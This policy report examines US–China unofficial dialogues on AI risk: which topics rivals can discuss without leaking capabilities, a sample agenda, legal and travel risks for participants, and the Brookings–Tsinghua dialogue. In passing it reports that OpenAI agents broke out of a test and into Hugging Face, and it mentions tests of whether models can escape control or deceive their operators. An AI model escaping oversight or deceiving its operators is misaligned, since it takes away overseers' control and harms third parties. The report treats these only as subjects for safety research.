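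The race for the atomic bomb has been cited as a case where ignorance of a rival's progress did harm. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

It is hard to judge whether AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. AI development has involved both kinds of progress. Both models also assume a single finishing line, but AI companies have overtaken one another many times. The models treat each competitor as one rational decision-maker, which poorly describes the US government or a large company.

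Enmity may be the most useful part of the models for someone running a dialogue, because lowering it always reduces the risk in the version by Armstrong and colleagues. In the table, two teams with full enmity and private knowledge face a 33 percent risk when µ is 2. If a dialogue revealed everything but halved their enmity, the risk would fall to 23 percent. A meeting of scientists is unlikely to halve the enmity between two states, but by this calculation some disclosure could be worth accepting in exchange for better relations.

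Diffusion can narrow the gap between competitors, which is dangerous in the model with full information, but it does not always make a race worse. *The IAEA Solution* describes another model in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes reduce the risk without anyone to enforce it, but it does not justify leaks, because the leader must deliberately decide to share.

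IAPS considers national security a stronger reason to worry about disclosure than racing is. It is unsure whether dialogues make people overestimate their rivals. Participants may boast about secret projects that nobody in the room can check, but conversation may also correct exaggerated fears. IAPS suggests debriefing participants afterwards to find out whether they came away with a distorted impression.

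### What rivals could share safely

For its 2024 list of lower-risk topics, IAPS asked whether people could usefully discuss a subject without using technical details or information about capabilities that was not already public. It relied on its own reasoning and the published literature, since nobody has measured how much information leaks from real dialogues. IAPS found suitable topics in seven areas, from company practices to international institutions, but in most of these areas a suitable topic is closely related to a risky one.

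| Area | Lower-risk topic | Riskier topic nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | How to arrange an outside audit | How auditors test a particular model, which may reveal its design or training data |
| National regulation | Whether one regulator or several should oversee AI | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | What researchers should and should not publish | How a company protects its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned |
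| Safety methods | How to detect that a model is behaving abnormally | How to improve the human feedback used in training |
| Safety tests | Whether a model can escape human control | Whether a model can help someone build a weapon |

Two other safety methods on the list are keeping AI systems from different developers safe when they interact and training models not to seek power. Neither does much to make a single model more capable. Methods for blocking misuse need more care, because the two countries disagree about what misuse is. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a better filter for bomb-making instructions might also block political criticism more effectively.

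The last row distinguishes two kinds of safety test by how easily a rival could misuse their methods. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, testers often try to bring it out through careful instructions or extra training. A rival could use the same steps to obtain a model that helps with weapons. IAPS found it harder to imagine a rival using a model's ability to escape its operators as a weapon, so it considered tests for this ability safer to share, including some unpublished methods, though it acknowledged that the methods could help people build more capable AI agents. This view has been harder to defend since 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, making their escape also a cyberattack on another company.

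Bucknall and colleagues studied joint technical research, which usually requires more sharing than conversation does. They asked whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or allow sabotage. They compared four areas and judged two easier to share than the other two.

The first is verification, by which they mean checking any claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Checking a claim usually adds nothing to a model's abilities, and the parties can limit in advance what an inspector learns. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner who helped design the checking system could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues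 suggest developing these systems in public and paying people to find flaws.

The other easier area is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Participants here mostly write down what everybody already knows. The danger is political, because countries and companies often use standards to favour their own products.

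Bucknall and colleagues were more cautious about shared infrastructure, because a computing cluster built for safety research can also be used to train an AI weapon. They were cautious about evaluations for the same reason as IAPS, and added that a good test of a dangerous ability lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress. They still saw room for work on the reliability of tests, such as checking whether the questions were already in a model's training data.

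A convener can use the reasoning behind the ranking with some confidence, but should treat the ranking itself as expert opinion, because it is not based on formal scoring and does not compare the benefits of each area. The general approach has some historical support. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. This was possible because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

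### What both sides already say

A topic that is safe to discuss can still be unproductive if the two sides do not recognise the same problem. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals line by line and classified 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed. Two authors then rated the agreement between the two countries' documents on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

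| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and other groups |
| Moderate | Bias; models that nobody can explain; failure in unfamiliar conditions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Audits; licensing; labelling AI content; testing models, including by simulated attack |
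| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; legal liability; pilot projects |

Agreement was thus strongest on relatively mild problems. On the gravest ones, the two countries sometimes mentioned the same danger but meant different things. American documents dealt with how much an AI model would add to a person's ability to make chemical or biological weapons. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but classed this information as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A draft Chinese standard in 2024 mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not. A convener could make this difference the subject of a first session, since the documents are published and neither side would have to reveal anything.

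The ratings depend on judgement, and the researchers did not formally measure how often different readers classified a passage the same way. The American evidence is also narrow, since 161 of its 189 passages came from nine executive branch documents, notably President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The researchers collected everything in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked the order. The American half of the comparison therefore describes the previous administration's policies, although the researchers argue that some, such as taking part in international standards, have lasted.

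People in both countries have also published material on the loss of human control over AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by prominent scientists, officials and company leaders. Computer scientists at Peking University had warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes far more intelligent, would by default end in catastrophe. Under a Chinese technical standard, companies should be careful with models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The collection shows that participants could discuss the subject at length without mentioning unpublished results. It doesn't show how common the concern is, because Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for people who acknowledged such risks.

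### What former negotiators expect to work

In a poll that Kimmel published in September 2026, track two participants and former negotiators who had served in talks under Obama, Trump and Biden rated twelve topics for government talks. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could lead to meaningful progress, and value meant the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

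The former negotiators put two topics above 50 percent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, where the governments already had the 2024 statement on human control to build on. The other was using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help there, but that the work itself would require close cooperation.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics ranked highest: the risk that AI will help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; the danger from non-state groups; and nuclear risk. He says that participants can discuss the first three in technical terms and that the two governments' interests generally align on them.

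In the text of his article, Kimmel does not say how many people answered the poll or how he chose them, so small differences between topics may mean nothing. The poll shows what some experienced people expect and where negotiators and track two participants disagree, but not how likely talks really are to succeed. The ratings are also for official talks, and a low rating may be a good reason to discuss a topic unofficially first.

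The ratings did not cover the risk of leaks. This is a serious gap because several of the leading topics concern weapons, and a careless detail often does the most harm on the subjects that most need discussion. A convener should therefore use Kimmel's results to choose the subject, and the work of IAPS and of Bucknall and colleagues to decide how much detail to allow.

A topic can also be unsuitable for political reasons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that official talks cover cyberattacks, help with weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. It would leave out export controls and any pressure on China to give up its open models, which China would see as an attempt to hold it back. It would also leave out Chinese access to American models. Anthropic found in April 2026 that its Mythos model could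 discover unknown weaknesses in software, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use it. The subject is now too sensitive in Washington, although access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves.

They do support talks on how to make open models safer. Users can change an open model and remove its protections without the developer knowing, and neither country has solved this problem. An organiser can often keep a contentious subject on the agenda in the same way, by replacing a demand made of one side with a technical question that both sides want answered.

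### An agenda for two days

The following example applies these findings to an invented meeting of American and Chinese AI scientists, with a few former officials. The participants have proposed eight items for discussion.

| Proposed item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an AI incident, and what a first warning should say | Discuss | The group would be agreeing on a definition and a form, which requires no secrets |
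| How to give outside testers enough access and independence | Discuss | The subject is the rules for testers, and nobody has to describe a particular model |
| How to report and repair flaws that AI finds in open-source software | Discuss | Both countries use the software, and the former negotiators thought progress was possible |
| How to confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Published work only | Unpublished details of chips or data-centre security could help a spy or a saboteur |
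| How to test whether a model can escape human control | Published work only | New methods could help someone build a more capable agent, and could reveal what a laboratory's models can do |
| How to stop non-state groups from using AI to make biological weapons | Published work only | The subject is valuable, but private test results could reveal both methods and abilities |
| Which instructions and training bring out a model's knowledge of weapons or hacking | Exclude | The answer would be capability diffusion in its plainest form |
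| What each side's unreleased models can do | Exclude | The answer would be unintended disclosure, and nobody in the room could check it |

The organiser could give the first day to the three open items and begin with incidents, because the group can finish that session with a draft form. Open items still need limits. In the software session, for example, participants can discuss whom to inform about a flaw and how long to wait before publishing it, but they should not describe a flaw that nobody has repaired, because an attacker could use it right away.

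The second day would cover the items restricted to published work. The organiser should choose two or three papers for each item and send them out several weeks in advance. Participants can then explain the papers, criticise them and suggest new research, but should not say whether their own laboratory has obtained the same result. This rule is hard to follow, because an engineer from a leading company who remarks that a published method "doesn't work" may have disclosed an unpublished experiment. An expert can also teach a rival something by saying which of a paper's steps matter.

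Biological weapons need particular care, because participants may infer from the dangers the other side emphasises what it has seen in its own models. The organiser can reduce this problem by choosing the papers and asking an independent biologist to introduce them, so that neither side sets the order of subjects. Participants can keep to questions such as who should have access to a powerful biology model and what a company should do about a suspicious user.

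The decision on escape tests is stricter than IAPS recommended in 2024. It deprives the group of some useful unpublished knowledge, and an organiser whose participants all work on openly available models might reasonably relax it.

Nuclear risk is not on the agenda despite its high rating, because this group lacks the right expertise. A dialogue with retired officers and arms control specialists would suit it better. Export controls are also not on the agenda. If someone raises them, the chair can allow a short exchange before returning to the programme.

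Before the meeting, the organiser should send the table to both sides and let either move an item to a stricter category without giving a reason, since the reason itself could reveal sensitive information. Both sides should have to agree before an item moves to a looser category.

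## Protecting participants and the channel

A careful agenda can keep secrets out of a discussion, but a participant may still get into trouble for attending. No one is known to have been prosecuted in either country for taking part in an unofficial dialogue on AI. Participants are more likely to be refused a visa, be forbidden to travel by their employer, receive a letter from a congressional committee or have a problem with a research grant. The table lists the main rules and any known use of them against unofficial dialogues.

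| Rule | Date | Known use against an unofficial dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| US Logan Act | 1799 | No prosecution, but the State Department cited it when refusing passports for a peace conference in 1917 |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | 1938 | None against an AI dialogue; a prosecution of nuclear peace campaigners failed in 1951 |
| US financial sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | 1977 | None against an AI dialogue, though a scientific conference misapplied them in 2026 |
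| US reporting rules for people with security clearances | 2017 | None in public |
| US export controls on technical knowledge, under the Export Control Reform Act | 2018 | None |
| Chinese exit controls, under the Exit and Entry Administration Law | 2013 | None in public |
| Chinese Counter-Espionage Law | 2014, broadened in July 2023 | None against an AI dialogue |
| Chinese State Secrets Law | 1989, latest revision in force since May 2024 | None in public |

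### The Logan Act

Congress passed the Logan Act after George Logan, a Pennsylvania doctor and political opponent of President Adams, sailed to France in 1798 to try to prevent a war. The act forbids American citizens to communicate "directly or indirectly" with a foreign government without U.S. authorization if they intend to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Logan Act* (2020), an opinion written for the attorney general, concludes that the law is constitutional and enforceable.

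Prosecutors have rarely used the Logan Act. A grand jury indicted a Kentucky farmer in 1803 for a newspaper article, and another indicted Jonas Levy in 1852 for a letter urging the president of Mexico to reject a treaty. The farmer apparently fled, and prosecutors dropped the case against Levy when the Mexican president would not hand over the letter. The Congressional Research Service, which dates Levy's case to 1853, also counts two prosecutions and no convictions. In 1964 a federal judge suggested that the law might be too vague to be constitutional. The Justice Department supported repeal in the late 1970s, but Congress kept the law.

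The US government came closest to using the Logan Act against a dialogue in 1917, when it refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm. Secretary of State Robert Lansing warned that attending would break the law. His department said it would not invoke the act against unofficial conferences that discussed "peace in the abstract", but it objected to Stockholm because enemy governments had given some delegates semi-official status and because the conference was meant to influence the terms of peace.

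The same distinction is useful for AI dialogues. A session on how to test whether a model can deceive its operators is close to discussing peace in the abstract. If the American participants instead drafted terms for easing chip controls and asked their Chinese colleagues to take those terms to a ministry, the meeting would be more like Stockholm. The Justice Department's lawyers also thought that a "dispute" could include any matter under official negotiation, even a friendly one. More AI subjects may therefore fall under the law now that the two governments hold formal talks about them.

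A citizen who has the government's permission does not break the law, and the permission need not be formal. Officials have sometimes given it by inviting someone to join a mission or by approving a visa for a stated purpose. When private negotiators tried to free prisoners from Cuba in 1961, a Justice Department lawyer thought their talks might have been legally doubtful if President Kennedy had not said he had no objection. But an organiser should not assume that an official's failure to answer an email amounts to permission.

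Most participants are very unlikely to be prosecuted. But an opponent can still accuse them of breaking the law, and they cannot point to a ruling that clears them because no court has settled the law's limits.

### Registration, clearances and congressional letters

The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people to register with the Justice Department if they engage in political activity in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, such as a government or political party. It exempts genuine academic and scientific work. A scientist who goes to a dialogue and reports his own views would not normally have to register, but one who lobbied Congress for a proposal at a Chinese ministry's request might.

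In 1951 prosecutors charged W. E. B. Du Bois and other leaders of the Peace Information Center, which had circulated a petition against nuclear weapons, with failing to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The judge acquitted them. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under the act for conduct resembling traditional espionage, though a successor could withdraw that instruction.

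Congressional committees can make the same accusation without having to prove it. In 2018, Republican leaders of the House Natural Resources Committee asked the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, whether its work in China meant that it should register as a foreign agent. The group had to answer, and it denied acting for China. In September 2024, Georgia Tech announced that it would leave a joint institute in Shenzhen. The House select committee on China had investigated its partnership with Tianjin University, which was on the Entity List. Neither case concerned a dialogue, but a committee could ask a convener the same questions, as happened to Pugwash.

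Security clearances affect the former officials and defence contractors whom a convener most wants to invite. Since 2017 clearance holders have generally needed approval for private foreign travel and have had to report some continuing relationships with foreigners. The standard application form has also asked about conferences attended abroad in the previous seven years. Agencies do not usually publish their decisions, so outsiders cannot know whether anyone has lost a clearance for attending a dialogue.

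### Technical knowledge as an export

Under US export rules, an American who explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen has exported it, even if both are in California. The rules exempt published information, much basic research intended for publication, and what speakers say at conferences open to the interested public.

The privacy that lets participants speak freely also disqualifies a closed dialogue from that last exemption. This matters only for unpublished knowledge that the rules control. Participants need no licence to discuss a form for reporting accidents, but an engineer may need one to describe her employer's unpublished methods.

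The government is not known to have applied these rules to a dialogue, but it did prosecute John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, under the separate law on weapons exports. He received a four-year sentence in 2009 for sharing data from a military drone project with Chinese and Iranian students. The case shows that teaching can count as exporting, though it involved an Air Force contract and was far from an ordinary conversation about safety.

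### What Chinese participants risk

The 2023 revision of China's Counter-Espionage Law extended it beyond state secrets to other documents, data and materials related to "national security and interests". The revised State Secrets Law adds "work secrets", which are not officially state secrets but could do harm if leaked. A laboratory's private test results might fall into either category. A foreign organiser cannot tell where the limits are, and the Chinese participant may not know either.

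The case of Dong Yuyu, an editor at the Communist Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, shows how little contact with foreigners can lead to an espionage conviction. Police detained him in February 2022 after he had lunch with a Japanese diplomat in Beijing, and in November 2024 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison. His family said the court described the Japanese diplomats he had met as agents of a spy organisation. Dong was not taking part in an AI dialogue, but like many dialogue participants, he routinely met foreigners and discussed politics with them as part of his work.

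People with access to state secrets need permission to go abroad and remain under restrictions for a time after they leave their posts. Many state universities and institutes also require other staff to get approval for foreign trips, and some institutions hold employees' passports. An employer can stop a scientist from attending without a public decision, and the organiser may hear only that the scientist is busy.

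In February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to the newspaper, officials feared that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them to gain bargaining power. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities on their return. Beijing has published no such rule, and Chinese experts have continued to attend dialogues, so this seems to have been advice to selected people rather than a general ban. The advice is still a good reason to offer a venue outside the United States.

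The American government has made travel harder for Chinese experts too. *The New York Times* reported in April 2019 that the government had cancelled or begun reviewing the visas of as many as thirty Chinese scholars and policy experts over the previous year. One of them, Wu Baiyi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that he lost his visa after attending an event at the Carter Center in Atlanta, and that the FBI had questioned him. His account suggests something close to a direct penalty for taking part in an unofficial meeting, although the government did not explain its reasons publicly.

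Foreigners who travel to China also risk being detained over a dispute between governments. In December 2018, China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group. Canada had just arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request. China released Kovrig in September 2021, when Meng was allowed to go home. China accused him of spying, but the timing suggests that it was retaliating for Meng's arrest. If so, a careful agenda would not have protected him.

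### When a partner is sanctioned

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large AI models, on its Entity List. The department said Zhipu's research was helping to modernise the Chinese military, and the company replied that the decision had no factual basis. In March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which demanded that the listing be withdrawn. A year earlier the academy had co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, and Zhipu's chief executive had signed the meeting's statement.

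No dialogue is confirmed to have ended because of either listing, and IDAIS met in Shanghai in July 2025, after both. It is harder to find out whether other organisers quietly stopped inviting people from the two institutions.

The Entity List restricts exports. It does not forbid Americans to meet or talk to the organisations on it, but it can considerably limit technical discussion. An American can share much unpublished but ordinary technology with a Chinese university without a licence, but would need one to share the same material with a listed organisation. Americans can discuss published papers with anyone. A convener with a listed partner can therefore continue the dialogue as long as participants keep to published work and nobody hands over software or equipment.

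Treasury sanctions go much further. Americans may not provide services to "Specially Designated Nationals", the people and organisations on the Treasury's main blocking list, and hosting someone at a workshop could count as a service. A convener who confuses the two lists may break the law or exclude people unnecessarily.

The second mistake caused a dispute in 2026 at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. On 23 March its organisers announced a rule against submissions from sanctioned institutions and linked to the Treasury's broad search tool, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the rule seemed to exclude companies such as Huawei and the chip maker SMIC. The China Association for Science and Technology called for a boycott. It accused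 the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

The organisers reversed the rule after four days. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers and apologised for linking to restrictions much broader than those it had to follow. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only Specially Designated Nationals and people or institutions that NeurIPS reasonably believes represent or are affiliated with them. This version wrongly places the sanctions office in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

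The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the dispute continued after the apology and reversal. Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn travel funding for scientists who wanted to attend, and some Chinese researchers had refused to help oversee the review of papers. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had made a similar mistake in 2019, when it barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban within days. A convener who is unsure about a listing should get legal advice before announcing anything, because an unnecessary exclusion can offend people who will not return even after an apology.

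Conditions on research grants can create problems even where sanctions do not. On 8 July 2026 the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of research, announced that it would stop funding collaborations with organisations on twelve government lists. According to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*, senior researchers also could not hold a position at a listed organisation or accept research support from one during their grant. The foundation planned to apply the policy from 1 October and require researchers to certify compliance, as the University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* (2026) explains. The lists include many Chinese universities and institutes.

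A conversation at a dialogue is probably not "research in collaboration", but a joint paper that results from one might be, and an offer from a listed host to fund such work creates a second problem. A false certification could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who deceive it. *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), a note by the law firm Steptoe, advises grant holders to review their outside activities as well as their formal partnerships. A bill in the U.S. House, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would extend a similar ban to all federal research funding, but it is not law.

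A listing also changes what the Chinese side wants to discuss. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese contacts at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 asked for removal from American lists more often than for anything else. Graylin thinks Washington could remove a few non-sensitive companies as a trial, because it could reverse the decision. Sceptics reply that this would give China real capability in return for goodwill. Participants can discuss the argument, but the convener should tell a listed partner at the start that the meeting cannot get it off the list.

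### Before anyone travels

The first protection is a legal review, which should start before the invitations go out. A lawyer should check the convener, donors, hosts and participants' employers against the relevant government restriction lists. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, warns its researchers that these lists rest on different laws and carry different restrictions. The lawyer should check again before the meeting, because a government can add an institution after the invitations go out. The convener also needs advice from a Chinese lawyer and should ask Chinese participants to check their employers' rules.

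Organizers should next inform each government about the meeting without asking for instructions. They can send a short note that gives the date, purpose, hosts, funders and agenda, and offer a briefing afterwards. They should not ask officials to approve the guest list or suggest what participants should say. If an official asks a participant to deliver a message anyway, the participant should either refuse or tell the group where the message came from.

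Participants from the two countries may not be able to take part on equal terms. An American professor can often travel after notifying their employer, while a Chinese professor may need permission, which may come with instructions. The organiser cannot remove this difference but can avoid making it worse, for example by sending invitations early enough for an employer to approve the trip.

Every participant should then sign a statement that they speak only for themselves. It could read: "I am attending in a personal capacity. I have no authority to negotiate for any government or organisation, and nothing I say commits one." After visiting Cuba in 1975, Senator George McGovern similarly said that he had no authority to negotiate and had "come to listen and learn". Guest and colleagues recommend that facilitators repeat the point during the meeting and steer the discussion away from the wider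 relationship between the countries.

Such a statement gives a participant something to show a suspicious employer or journalist. It would help less in court, where prosecutors could look at what the person did. A participant who works for a sanctioned employer is also still linked to that employer, even with the statement.

### Names, notes and telephones

The Chatham House Rule protects ideas as well as speakers. If nobody outside knows that a sensible proposal came from a controversial person, opponents cannot use that person's name to discredit it. But, as Guest and colleagues acknowledge, people who cannot be quoted by name are harder to hold responsible for what they say.

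The rule is only a promise, and a legal order can override it. A congressional committee can subpoena an organiser's notes, and a Chinese participant may have to tell officials who said what. The organiser should explain this before the first session, because participants may otherwise speak as if the rule protected them like a conversation with a lawyer.

Organisers can also keep participants' names private. Guest and colleagues think it is sometimes wise to withhold names from the public, but neither possible nor desirable to withhold them from governments. A government that knows about a contact may still avoid it for fear of public criticism, as President Johnson's administration did with Pugwash. But hiding every name makes the meeting less credible and deprives participants of recognition for their work. Guest and colleagues suggest naming the participants who would benefit from it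 and stating that the list is incomplete.

Rules on devices should be stricter than rules on names. IAPS left espionage against dialogue participants out of its study of safe topics and hoped that someone else would examine it. Chinese rules in force since July 2024 allow state security officers to inspect electronic devices, and American border officers can search them too, so participants should assume that officials may read anything they carry. They should bring a phone and laptop with no work files or access to their employer's systems, and leave both outside the meeting room. The organiser should forbid recordings and automatic transcription, and keep one set of notes without names.

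After the meeting, the organiser should offer both governments the same written summary at about the same time. If Washington receives a detailed account and Beijing receives a paragraph, Chinese officials will have good reason to suspect that the channel serves the United States. Participants can add their own impressions but should not attribute remarks to named colleagues. The organiser should also ask participants privately whether anyone questioned them when they returned home, because a hostile interview is an early warning that the next meeting may be unsafe.

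### A plan for a leak

Organisers should assume that a private meeting will eventually become public. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* revealed that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, had convened the talks. Salman Shaikh, who runs the group, confirmed the meetings and explained their purpose. According to a participant, officials in Washington, London and Beijing had known about the meetings, so the report did not expose anyone as having hidden them from those governments.

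A plan for a leak can fit on one page. It should name one person who will speak to journalists and include a short statement of the dialogue's purpose, its funders and the fact that no participant represented a government. The organiser should warn the participants before answering the press, starting with those who could face the most serious consequences at home. Nobody should deny that the meeting took place, because a denial could do more damage than the original report.

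The plan should also cover worse cases, such as police detaining a participant. It should list whom the organiser would call, usually the family, a lawyer and, for a foreigner, the embassy. Publicity may help some detainees and harm others, so each participant should say beforehand what they would want. The organiser should also decide who can suspend the dialogue.

### Secrecy and legitimacy

The 1975 Asilomar meeting of biologists was more open than most dialogues. The biologists invited journalists to watch, provided they held their stories until the meeting ended. Guest and colleagues, citing a 2015 case study by Katja Grace, report that the organiser, Paul Berg, thought this made the recommendations more legitimate. He wanted to avoid the appearance of "a secretive meeting of scientists" whose conclusion everybody else had to accept.

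The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad later adopted recommendations from Asilomar. No one can say how much the journalists contributed to this, because the scientists also had the expertise that the funding agencies needed. Despite the openness, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of the experiments at Harvard and MIT in the summer of 1976. The journalists could watch the discussion but not broaden it, because the scientists had set the agenda themselves and left out biological weapons.

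Participants in an AI dialogue could look disloyal if a newspaper quoted them, a risk that few of the biologists at Asilomar faced. With journalists in the room, American and Chinese participants would probably recite official positions, and some of the Chinese would stay away. Guest and colleagues think confidentiality generally matters more than the kind of legitimacy Berg wanted, and they are probably right about private exchanges of ideas.

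The case for openness is stronger when a group wants other people to follow its conclusions. The public loses little by not hearing participants compare how they define an AI accident, but if they propose rules for every AI company, the companies and citizens affected can reasonably ask who wrote the rules and who paid for the meeting. A good compromise is to hold the discussions in private but disclose the dialogue's existence, purpose, funders and any recommendations, with the names of those willing to support them. Journalists could attend a final session, once the participants have decided what to say publicly.

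### What a determined government can still do

These protections cannot make a government let someone travel. The United States or China can refuse a visa, and Chinese officials can stop a citizen from leaving on national security grounds. Meeting in Singapore avoids the need for an American or Chinese visa, but it does not help a scientist whose employer has kept his passport. He might be able to join by video call if the dialogue does not need to be confidential, but everyone should assume that officials are listening.

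Confidentiality also fails against a government that is willing to use its powers. The government can watch a hotel, search a phone or question a participant without the organiser's list of names. Clean devices limit what officials can find, and notes without names limit what a subpoena can produce, but neither helps if another participant reports everything.

The legal review and the written statement work best against honest mistakes and weak accusations. They would have kept NeurIPS from having to apologize, and they could help an American answer a committee's letter. They would have done little to protect Kovrig or Dong, because the Chinese authorities decided what counted as spying. Informing a government beforehand is more useful, since officials who knew about a meeting find it harder to act surprised. But a new minister or president may not feel bound by what the previous one allowed.

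The organiser should explain these limits to candidates before they accept, in person or through a trusted colleague if a written warning could cause trouble. Candidates who decline should not have to give a reason.

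## Carrying ideas from experts to governments

People who accept these risks usually hope that someone in government will use their conclusions. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is the best case for checking whether this happens, because its members have publicly described their methods and some of them link the dialogue to a statement by two presidents.

### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began

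In July 2019 CISS, the Tsinghua research centre, held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. Afterwards, Brookings staff asked Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place three months later. Xiao Qian of CISS gave this account at a public webinar in January 2025, which is recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

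Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explained the American side's reasons for it. AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. The founders feared that each government would see the other investing in military AI, assume the worst and invest more, until they ended up in a war neither wanted. They chose a dialogue between two countries because they believed norms against spreading nuclear weapons had begun between the superpowers and then reached everyone else. This simplifies the history, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew partly out of an Irish proposal at the United Nations.

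Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy for the first half of the Biden administration, later took over the American delegation. Xiao said the Chinese side could draw on nearly thirty experts and the American side on more than twenty. Not all of them attend every round, but the Chinese experts also meet among themselves to keep up with the technology. Most participants who spoke at the webinar specialized in security or foreign policy.

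The Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, and its founder, the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, opened the webinar. He traced the dialogue to his own conversation with "a very senior leader" and promoted his slogan for military AI, "no harm to citizens". Just before Forrest spoke, Kahl had reminded the audience that Brookings was independent and that speakers gave only their own views. Pugwash's organisers would have understood why that reminder was needed, though Forrest was speaking at a public event, more than five years after the dialogue began.

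By then the group had held eleven rounds and was planning the next for February 2025, alongside the Munich Security Conference. Li counted twelve rounds by early 2026, so meetings seem to have become less frequent, unless that count was already out of date.

### Memos, invented crises and a glossary

The group published nothing for its first few years. Meserole thinks this reduced the pressure on members, because they did not have to defend results in public while they were still getting to know each other.

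Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos setting out how each understood a subject. Meserole found the memos on how AI systems fail the most useful. If an American general thinks Chinese commanders don't know how easily an image-recognition system can mistake a bus for a missile launcher, he will expect them to deploy such a system soon and will want to deploy his own first, even if it isn't ready. A memo in which Chinese experts describe the same weakness gives his colleagues a reason to slow down. Meserole believes the memos helped answer people who wanted to rush military AI into use. However, the memos could show only what Chinese scholars knew, which the Chinese army might still have ignored.

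Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, introduced fictional crises, at first as short written scenarios, to get participants away from their prepared remarks. One early set combined AI with nuclear weapons. The organisers had wondered whether the group was ready for this, but the discussion went well. Schneider wrote each accident so that either country could have caused it, which let participants look for ways to resolve the crisis before anyone had to defend a government. The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

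When the group could meet in person, it moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team and had to keep an AI system's mistake from escalating a conventional conflict. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist from Shanghai, remembered that nobody wanted to lose control and that almost everyone kept returning to the need for a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision instead of leaving it to the machine.

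The two sides began the glossary after discovering early on that they were using the same words differently. Xiao said they were encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the working group on terminology in September 2023, said its members looked for a definition of "meaningful human control" that everyone could accept and also worked out why the two countries understood the term differently.

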